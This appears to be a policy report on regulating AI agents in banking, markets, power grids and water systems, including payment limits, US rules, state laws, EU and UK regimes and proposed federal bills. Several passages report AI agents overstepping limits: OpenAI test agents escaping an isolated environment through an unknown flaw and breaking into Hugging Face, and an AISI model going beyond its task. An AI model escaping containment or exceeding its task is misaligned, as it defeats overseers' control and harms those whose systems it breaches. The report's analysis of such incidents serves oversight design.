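This argument assumes that review cannot catch the irreversible action, which Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge is a substantive claim about what review can do. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, because a check that can't catch an action can't prevent its harm. Stronger review left the loss unchanged in their simulations, but they built the same assumption into the simulations, so the results only confirm the algebra.

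Operators cannot undo some of an AI system's actions. Nobody can recall stolen data, and shutting down the system does not repair a burst water main. Whether they can stop other actions in time depends on how engineers design the system. A wire payment is final once sent, for example, but a bank could hold each large payment for ten minutes so that a reviewer or a second program could cancel it.

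The assumption also doesn't hold when a failure gives some warning. OpenAI received an alert twelve days before its agents entered Hugging Face. Stopping the test then would probably have prevented the break-in, including the irreversible theft of private code. Monitoring could have worked in that case, and the weak point was the decision that followed the alert. A bad update that made every agent send wrong payments in the same minute would fit the assumption much better.

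The result is a weak argument against monitoring in general, but a stronger one for listing the irreversible actions an agent could take and deciding which it may take alone, before anyone switches it on. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how many firms depend on one model. Their formula suggests that restricting what the agents may do would also work, and a bank can do that without waiting for its competitors.

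### Limits set in advance

AISI drew a similar lesson from its incident. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to restrict in advance how far it could get. A bank has several ways to do the same with an agent that sends payments:

| Limit | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size of $1 million per payment | Stops a single huge mistake | Many smaller mistakes that add up |
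| Maximum total of $20 million an hour | Caps the loss, whatever caused it | Nothing above the cap, but it also blocks genuine payments on a busy day |
| List of approved recipients | Keeps money away from strangers | Paying a known recipient twice |
| Ten-minute hold on each payment | Gives staff time to cancel | Mistakes that nobody looks for |
| Permission only to prepare payments | Leaves the final step to a person | Mistakes that the person approves without reading |

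The limits work better together. If an agent sent one payment of $1 million every ten seconds, the size limit alone would let it send $360 million in an hour. The hourly limit would stop it after 200 seconds, when it had sent $20 million. If all the recipients were on the approved list, the bank would know whom to ask for the money back.

None of these limits would stop an agent from failing to pay. An agent that withholds payments to save money breaks no rule about their size or recipients. Ordinary software could deal with this by sending all due payments by a fixed time, whether or not the agent has acted. Similarly, in a water plant, a simple controller could keep the chlorine dose above a safe minimum.

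A fixed limit that suits normal business might block urgent payments in a crisis, when customers are withdrawing far more than usual. Someone must then have the power to raise it, and that person will be under pressure. The mispriced orders at Goldman Sachs got through because one employee had lifted automatic blocks. Requiring two people to agree would make this less likely but add some delay.

Limits can also fail against a very capable agent. OpenAI had isolated the test from the internet, but its agents escaped by using a flaw that the barrier's maker didn't know about. A payment agent has less reason to look for such a flaw, and most banks will leave on the safeguards that OpenAI turned off. Still, a limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, accepting slower research as a result.

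A limit is harder to get around when another institution enforces it. The Federal Reserve, for example, restricts how far a bank may overdraw its Fed account during the day. A faulty agent that got past every check inside its own bank might still be unable to change a rule on the Fed's computers.

An outside institution can also add up the exposure of many firms. A bank that sets its agent's limit at $20 million an hour has presumably decided it could survive losing that much. If 100 banks set the same limit and use the same model, one fault could misdirect $2 billion in an hour. No single bank has the information to calculate that total, or much reason to lower its limit because of it.

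## Who oversees AI in critical systems now?

Regulators have some authority over moving a bank's money, running a grid's batteries and adding chemicals to a town's water, but most of it comes from rules that predate AI agents and apply regardless of the technology a firm uses. No federal agency has to approve an AI agent before it starts doing any of these jobs, and no American law requires anyone to add up the limits that different banks set for their agents.

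The legal force of these rules varies. An agency can fine a firm for breaking a regulation, but not for ignoring guidance, which only describes what the agency considers good practice. Bank examiners can still ask about anything that might endanger a bank and press it to change, even if no specific rule applies.

### The bank guidance that excludes AI agents

American banks are used to regulators examining their software. Since 2011, federal guidance has covered model risk management, which is how banks test, approve and monitor the models they rely on. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance in April 2026.

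The federal banking agencies' guidance on model risk leaves out agentic AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies describe generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from its scope. The OCC's bulletin to the banks it supervises, *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists the exclusion among its main points.

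The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It therefore applies to a program that forecasts how much cash a bank will need at 3 p.m., but not to an agent that reads the forecast and sends the money. It also excludes simple rule-based software. For the models it covers, the guidance advises banks to test them before use, have independent experts challenge them, keep an inventory of them and watch for declining performance.

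The guidance is weak even for the models it covers. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and they expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They kept the power to act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or operates unsafely. An examiner can't criticise a bank just for skipping a recommended test, but can if skipping it endangered the bank.

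The exclusion is defensible. The guidance is written for models that turn data into an estimate, which the bank can later compare with what happened. An agent produces a series of actions, may act differently the next time, and may run on a model that its supplier updates without asking the bank. Applying the old tests to agents might have created a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

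But the agencies did not replace it at the time. They told banks to rely on their own risk management for excluded tools, and said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described that request as planned.

Even if the agencies extended the guidance to AI agents, it would also do little about shocks that hit many banks at once. It advises each bank to consider whether its own models share data or assumptions that could make several of them fail together. A bank could do this carefully without knowing that fifty other banks had bought the same model.

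### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, when it published a framework for its examiners that covers agents. The title of its bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is misleading because the term refers to the technologies the OCC used to call AI, including ordinary ones. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.

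The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong. The OCC (2026) tells examiners they may judge a system by its potential consequences, the authority a bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal documents.

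The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the details in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before deploying an agent, a bank may write down what the agent can do, which systems it can reach and when staff should suspend it. For more autonomous agents, a bank may test how it would detect a failure, stop the agent and keep working without it. The OCC also suggests planning for outside agents that use a bank's channels, which would include a customer's shopping agent.

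These suggestions address many of the problems a bank faces in stopping a faulty agent, but banks do not have to follow them. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards or even supervisory expectations. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to add up their AI risks.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not join in issuing the framework. The OCC supervises only about a thousand banks, but they include the main banking arms of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, so its examiners see a large part of the payment system.

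Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, but many of these banks are small, and nearly all have a federal supervisor too.

### What bank regulators can do without new rules

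Federal law lets bank regulators order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and this power extends to the use of AI agents even though the guidance does not. If examiners found that an agent could send unlimited payments and nobody could stop it, they could require the bank to fix this. The standard is broad enough to cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but banks have little idea in advance of what it requires. It is also harder to prove that a practice is unsafe before it has caused a loss.

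Bank regulators have started asking banks about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) described questions about AI in routine bank examinations in June. In October, Anand and colleagues, citing unnamed sources, reported for Reuters that the Federal Reserve and two other top regulators were asking banks how they control autonomous systems, whether they use Chinese-developed technology, and whether they use agents for cyber defence. The Reuters article does not specify what would count as a bad answer or what would follow from one.

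Whether this is enough depends partly on how willing examiners are to use their powers. Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. But regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to reverse this, warning that the new policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. An examiner who must meet a high standard before objecting to a dangerous agent may wait until it has caused damage.

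One rule that clearly binds banks requires them to tell their regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The rule also covers system failures that badly disrupt a bank's services, so it would apply if an agent crashed and payments stopped. But the 36 hours begin when the bank determines that a serious incident has happened. If a faulty agent kept sending payments that looked normal, the bank might not find out for weeks.

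Bank regulators also have some authority over banks' suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, much as if the bank had done the work itself. They have long used this power on payment processors, and Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud site in Virginia in 2019. It is less clear whether the Act covers an AI developer that only sells access to a model.

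The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, is the body best placed to look across the whole financial system. Its research arm, the Office of Financial Research, can require financial companies to hand over data. In principle, the office could ask every large bank which model its payment agents use and how much money they may send. The council announced a working group on AI in December 2025, but regulators have not published a tally of these models and payment limits.

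Customers who let AI agents make payments for them may lose some of their legal protection against unauthorised transfers. Federal law limits how much a consumer can lose to such transfers. But if the consumer gave someone else access to the account, that person's transfers usually count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, even if the person went beyond what the consumer wanted. Regulators wrote this rule with relatives and carers in mind. If it also applies to software, a customer whose agent makes a large purchase they didn't ask for may have no claim against the bank.

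### Securities and futures markets

The SEC's Market Access Rule applies to brokers, and its Regulation SCI applies to exchanges and clearing houses, whether or not they use AI. Neither rule requires a firm to tell the SEC which decisions AI makes, and neither addresses the risk of AI agents at many firms selling at once for the same reason.

In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on how brokers and investment advisers use predictive technology, including AI. The rule addressed conflicts of interest, such as an app that nudges customers to trade more because the broker profits, and would have done little for market stability. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

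In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded futures firms that existing rules apply when they use AI. The advisory created no new duties. Since the agency abandoned Regulation AT, it has relied mainly on exchanges to prevent disruptive trading. A firm that trades futures only with its own money may therefore answer to its exchange and its broker for how its AI agent behaves, and have little direct contact with the CFTC until something goes wrong.

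### Binding rules for power, nuclear plants and water

NERC's reliability standards, which became mandatory under FERC's supervision in 2007, bind the companies that run the high-voltage grid. The standards don't mention AI agents but restrict them indirectly. The people who run the grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, so a utility could not simply replace its operators with software. Utilities also have to document changes to important control-room computers and check that each change leaves their security controls working. This is harder with a model that its supplier updates every few weeks than with a program that changes twice a year.

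The cybersecurity standards also give utilities a strong legal reason not to let most leading language models control a large grid directly. NERC wrote the standards for computers that a utility owns and keeps on its own premises, so it is difficult to show compliance when critical control software runs in someone else's cloud, as most of these models do. Nobody intended this as an AI safety rule, and it may not last, since NERC is revising the standards to accommodate cloud services.

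NERC's authority does not extend to local distribution lines. If one company's software runs thousands of small batteries on those lines, state rules cover how each battery connects, and the regional grid operator sets conditions for selling power in its market. But the company may not be among the utilities and generators that must follow NERC's standards, even if a single fault in its software could take more power off the grid than a large nuclear plant produces.

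Nuclear plants are the clearest exception to the lack of advance approval. Plant owners must get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission before making certain changes, including any that would more than minimally raise the chance that important safety equipment malfunctions. An AI system that controlled such equipment would almost certainly need approval. The document-search tool at Diablo Canyon is different because it doesn't operate anything. Because the federal government licenses the plants, it already has something like a licensing requirement for AI control in this sector, without an AI law.

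Water systems have much looser rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits contaminants in drinking water, no matter who or what controls the pumps. A 2018 law also requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their equipment, including automated systems, every five years. Neither rule requires a utility to test an AI controller before using it, and the contaminant limits apply to the controller's mistakes only after the water is contaminated.

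The EPA might struggle to go further without help from Congress. In March 2023, it told states to check water systems' cybersecurity during regular inspections, arguing that existing law allowed this. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and water industry groups joined them. A federal court put the requirement on hold, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Adding AI to the same inspections would invite a similar lawsuit.

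Everything else the federal government has produced on AI in infrastructure is advice that a utility can ignore. This includes the principles for operational technology from CISA and its partners, the profile NIST is preparing, and the Energy Department's testbeds. Advice can still gain legal force if a contract or state law refers to it, as has happened in Montana.

### State laws on AI in infrastructure

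In 2025, Montana enacted the Right to Compute Act, formally titled *An Act Generally Revising Laws Related to Technology* (Montana Legislature, 2025). The Act requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure under AI control, but this requirement is a single section of a law meant mainly to protect people from government restrictions on using computers.

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies when such a system controls a critical facility "in whole or in part". The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's AI risk framework or similar standards. The law binds deployers, not developers, and can cover private companies. Few other American laws deal so directly with AI that runs infrastructure.

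But the Act requires very little. The deployer must develop the policy "after deploying the system", so an AI could be running a dam's gates before anyone has written down what might go wrong. The policy must consider NIST's framework but need not follow it. Legislators also removed the strongest part of the original bill. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that the first version required deployers to be able to turn off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Companies can comply with the Act without this ability.

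Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* exempts technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations or generate content, provided it has an acceptable use policy that forbids unlawful content. That would probably exempt a chatbot that advises a control room. An agent that talks to operators and opens valves does more than the exemption describes, so the law probably covers it, but a court might have to decide.

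California lawmakers considered a much stricter approach. SB 833 would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor AI systems in real time and approve their actions before they took effect. The state Senate passed it in 2025, but it was not among the AI bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that year. The bill would have covered only state agencies, not California's private power companies, and the approval requirement would have been hard to apply to equipment that must react in less than a second.

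The better-known state AI laws mostly don't address AI that controls critical systems. California's frontier model law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado's law covers AI that helps decide whether someone gets a job, a loan or insurance. It can apply when a bank's AI rejects a mortgage application, but not when AI moves the bank's cash.

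### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order against some state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on states in other ways:

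- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
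- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful outputs.
- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The draft law was not supposed to preempt state rules on child safety, governments' own use of AI, or "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The last exemption covers state rules about the buildings and equipment that AI runs on, such as where a data centre can go, but not state rules about AI that runs a power grid.

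A year later, the order had brought about less change than either side expected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the federal attempts to override state laws so far is a statute. The FTC voted in July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have influenced that decision, but legislators had already delayed the original law because of industry complaints.

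ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

The order poses little threat to Montana's law, which is hard to call onerous. But it might discourage a state from passing a bill like SB 833, if legislators fear a lawsuit or losing federal money. It also creates no federal safety rule to replace any state law it removes. If a state dropped a requirement for shutdown switches at water plants, no federal requirement would take its place.

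Federal officials may be overseeing AI developers more closely than the published rules suggest. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a lawsuit in which a non-profit ethics group accuses the administration of secretly regulating frontier models and withholding information about it. Such a review could catch a dangerous flaw before banks and utilities buy a model, but regulators would not learn from it what those buyers then let the model control.

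### The Financial Stability Board's practices

International bodies have written the most specific advice on AI agents in finance. The Financial Stability Board proposed 12 sound practices in June 2026 and published the final version in October. The practices include the advice described earlier on approval triggers, rubber-stamping and AI suppliers.

The FSB has no legal power over any bank. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, and they decide for themselves what to adopt. When the FSB endorses a key international standard, such as the rules on how much capital banks need, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank can assess whether a country meets it, and a poor result is embarrassing. The AI practices are not a standard, so a country that ignores them faces no such assessment.

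The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) practices could still influence American banks. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the SEC all belong to the FSB, and examiners can now consult them to see what good control of an AI agent looks like. Large multinational banks may also find it simpler to follow one set of practices everywhere. But doing so would not stop many firms from using the same model.

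### How the European Union and Britain compare

The EU's AI Act explicitly covers AI in infrastructure. It treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer must test such a system, manage its risks, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The deployer must assign trained people to watch it and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

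The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them to December 2, 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives utilities a reason to install AI before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

The category may also be narrower than it sounds. In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers describe safety components as things that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to work, such as equipment that monitors water pressure. By that description, an AI alarm at a treatment plant is high-risk, while the AI that runs the pumps might not be. In finance, the high-risk list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading or payments, where an error could spread furthest.

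Europe is further ahead in overseeing technology suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, EU financial supervisors can designate a technology company as critical and oversee it directly. They can demand information, inspect its sites and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily turnover. It can reject the recommendations, but supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service.

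The Act also makes every financial firm keep a register of its technology contracts and give it to supervisors. American regulators lack roughly this information, although the register does not show what an AI agent may do without approval. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can therefore examine the data centres that many banks share more easily than the models that run in them.

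Britain's financial regulators have had similar powers since January 2025. They can set rules for "critical third parties", require them to test their resilience and, in extreme cases, stop them from serving financial firms. But the powers cover a company only once the Treasury has designated it, and in January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not designated any in the regime's first year. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its regulators rely on general rules for banks and markets. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because the central banks fear that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected.

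### Gaps in American oversight

American oversight is strongest when a regulator already supervises the firm that runs the AI and can measure the harm an error would cause. It is weakest when the harm comes from several firms at once, or when the sector's regulator does not supervise the company that controls the equipment.

| Situation | What binds now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's agent sends payments | A general duty to operate safely; a 36-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents | Any required test, spending limit or shutdown switch |
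| A customer's own agent makes purchases | Consumer payment law | A clear rule on who pays when the agent misunderstands its owner |
| Many banks use the same AI model | A power to examine some suppliers | A record of which banks use the model for what, and a limit on the total at risk |
| A broker's AI sends orders to an exchange | The Market Access Rule | Any check on many firms trading alike within their own limits |
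| AI changes settings in a grid control room | NERC standards on operators and computer security | A test of whether the AI makes good decisions |
| One program runs thousands of small batteries | State connection rules and regional market rules | A national limit on how much power one software fault could remove |
| AI doses a town's drinking water | Limits on contaminants; a risk assessment every five years | A check on the AI before it does harm |
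| An AI failure in the power grid stops payments | Separate rules for each sector | One agency responsible for both ends of the failure |

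## What forms of federal oversight and licensing have been proposed?

Members of Congress, AI companies and the Trump administration have suggested several ways to fill these gaps, but none had become law by December 2026. Some of the first proposals, in 2023, would have set rules for firms that let AI run infrastructure. Most later ones apply to the companies that build frontier models and would place no new duties on a bank or utility that puts an AI system in control.

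The bills still before Congress will lapse if they do not pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, though members can reintroduce them in the next one.

### Certifying AI that runs infrastructure

The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2024), or S. 3312, came closer than any other bill to regulating deployments. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2023 with six other senators. The Senate Commerce Committee sent a rewritten version to the full Senate in December 2024.

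The rewritten bill covered "critical-impact" AI, which included systems used to directly manage transport, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, water or hazardous materials. The system also had to pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. The bill covered AI that helps a person make a decision as well as AI that acts alone, so software that advises control room staff could have qualified.

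The firm deploying the system would have had most of the work to do:

1. At least 30 days before putting the system into use, the firm would assess its risks. It would update the assessment at least every two years.
2. It would send the Commerce Department a report within 90 days of finishing each assessment.
3. Commerce would write testing standards, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and unions.
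4. Once a standard was in force, the firm would certify to Commerce that its system complied.

The bill would have been much weaker than licensing. Firms would have certified their own systems, and Commerce could not have kept a system off the market based on the contents of a risk report. The deadlines would also have let a utility finish its assessment 30 days before turning on an AI controller and send the report 60 days after turning it on.

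If Commerce found a violation, it could order the firm to fix the problem. If the firm did too little, Commerce could impose a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. For a $5 million control system, the maximum fine would be $10 million. Only an intentional violation could lead to a ban on deploying the system.

The bill would have required developers to tell deployers about a model's training data, its known limitations and the uses the developer prohibited. This may have been its most useful requirement, because a small power company can't find these things out by itself and a developer has little reason to volunteer them.

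NERC's standards may not reach a private company that controls thousands of small batteries. S. 3312 could also have covered such a company if the Department of Homeland Security considered the batteries critical infrastructure. But the bill applied only to nongovernmental deployers, so it apparently would have left out the publicly owned utilities that supply most Americans with water. It had no section displacing state law. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

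The bill's list of infrastructure did not include finance, which Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy addressed separately in the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act of December 2023. Their bill would have directed the Financial Stability Oversight Council to coordinate regulators' response to AI threats, including those from algorithmic trading, and to find gaps in existing rules. It would also have tripled SEC penalties for fraud and market manipulation involving AI. It would not have given banks any new testing duties, and it lapsed at the same time as S. 3312.

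### Safety brakes and licences

Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed a stricter approach in May 2023. The government would define a class of high-risk AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, water systems, emergency response and city traffic. Operators would have to build in "safety brakes" that let people slow or stop the AI, and test them regularly. Microsoft compared these to the brakes on elevators and high-speed trains.

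The AI would also have to run in a licensed data centre that could stop it if the operator failed to. This second safeguard is useful because a utility that has lost control of its network may also be unable to shut down the AI. But whoever ran the data centre would have to know when stopping the AI was safe, because cutting off a grid controller at the wrong moment could cause the blackout the shutdown was meant to prevent.

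The same paper called for licences to develop the most capable AI models. Microsoft had a commercial interest in both ideas, since it runs data centres and could afford to meet licensing rules that might keep out smaller rivals. The paper did not propose specific penalties or say which state laws should survive. Congress never adopted the plan, and Montana's legislators dropped a similar requirement from their 2025 law.

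In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a new federal licensing body. Companies would need a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get one, they would have to test models before release, manage risks, control the quality of their data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by AI could sue.

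The framework left important details open, including the size of the penalties and which uses besides facial recognition were high-risk. It suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the federal body and did not call for preempting state law. The two senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill, but two years later they introduced a narrower bill that required testing.

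### Federal testing of frontier models

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a common threshold for identifying frontier models. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and, on request, hand over materials such as code and model weights (the numbers set in training). The department would look for dangers such as loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure.

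A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires only participation, so a developer could still release a model that got poor results. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill would not displace state law. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

S. 5616, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2024, proposed a federal reviewer before Hawley and Blumenthal did. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it lapsed within weeks.

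### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have produced the most detailed federal plan. They began with a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It also covered workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Days before the draft appeared, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

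In July, they and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must publish a safety framework | Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
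| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws it would displace | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks |
| How long it would displace them | Three years | No end date |
| State laws on the use of AI | Remain in force | Remain in force |

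A safety framework explains how a developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers above the $1 billion threshold would also have to register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their frameworks. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, which include losing control of a model. The escape of OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as one, but a duty to report incidents afterward would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

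The closest supervision is for the very largest developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would work as follows:

1. The developer hires an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department.
2. The verifier examines the developer's framework, management and safeguards, and recommends changes.
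3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate.
4. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
5. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days by provisional order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after reviewing the facts again.

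Under the FRONTIER Act, only verifiers would need a licence. Developers could release models without approval, but would be subject to inspections and emergency stop orders. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and later challenge a final order in court.

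The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model could pass. A bank regulator would probably not accept this reasoning from a bank, because the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

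The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that tying the rules to AI spending spares smaller companies, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the bill's preemption of state safeguards and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containment (keeping a model inside its test environment). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote on the bill in September.

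The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan proposed revisions in November. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

### A Senate power to block releases

The Senate is considering a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block the release of models it judges unsafe. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, though it is unclear which ones.

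A power to block is close to licensing but puts the burden on the government. A licensing law makes a developer wait for an official's approval, while a blocking law lets it go ahead unless an official says no in time. A short-staffed agency would therefore let more models through under a blocking law.

Thune and Klobuchar, the lead sponsors of S. 3312, are running the talks with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and says he is working with them on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The senators have therefore moved from regulating AI in power stations and waterworks to regulating AI models. Thune is now majority leader, which gives any agreement a better chance of reaching a vote than S. 3312 had.

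The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so the penalties and exact thresholds were unknown.

The SAFE AI Act, another proposal for regulating models, is only an outline. Readers can judge its aims from that, but whether it would apply to a particular bank or utility depends on its definitions.

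### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation. The Trump administration has considered a version of the idea. Such a body might settle the dispute over testing by having industry pay for the experts while a government agency supervises them.

FINRA is a private corporation, but its power comes from Congress. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations that write and enforce rules under SEC supervision. FINRA's predecessor registered the next year, and FINRA took its present form in a 2007 merger. Several features give it authority:

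- Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses that business.
- The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them.
- FINRA can inspect its members, fine them and suspend them. They can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
- Members' fees pay for most of its work, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget.

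An AI regulator would need its own law to work this way. Without one, it could set standards for companies that chose to join, as NERC did for utilities before the 2003 blackout, but it couldn't punish a company that left. An executive order could encourage companies to join but couldn't make membership a legal condition of selling AI.

Congress would also have to choose a government supervisor with real power over the new body. Courts have become stricter about requiring such supervision. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use unsupervised. No federal agency yet has authority over AI developers comparable to the SEC's authority over brokers.

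FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, few of them large enough to dominate it, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Each would therefore pay a large share of the budget of a body that regulated only those companies. Including the banks and utilities that deploy AI would spread the cost, but FINRA and NERC already regulate some of those firms, so the new body would need to divide the work with both regulators.

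### State attorneys general and preemption

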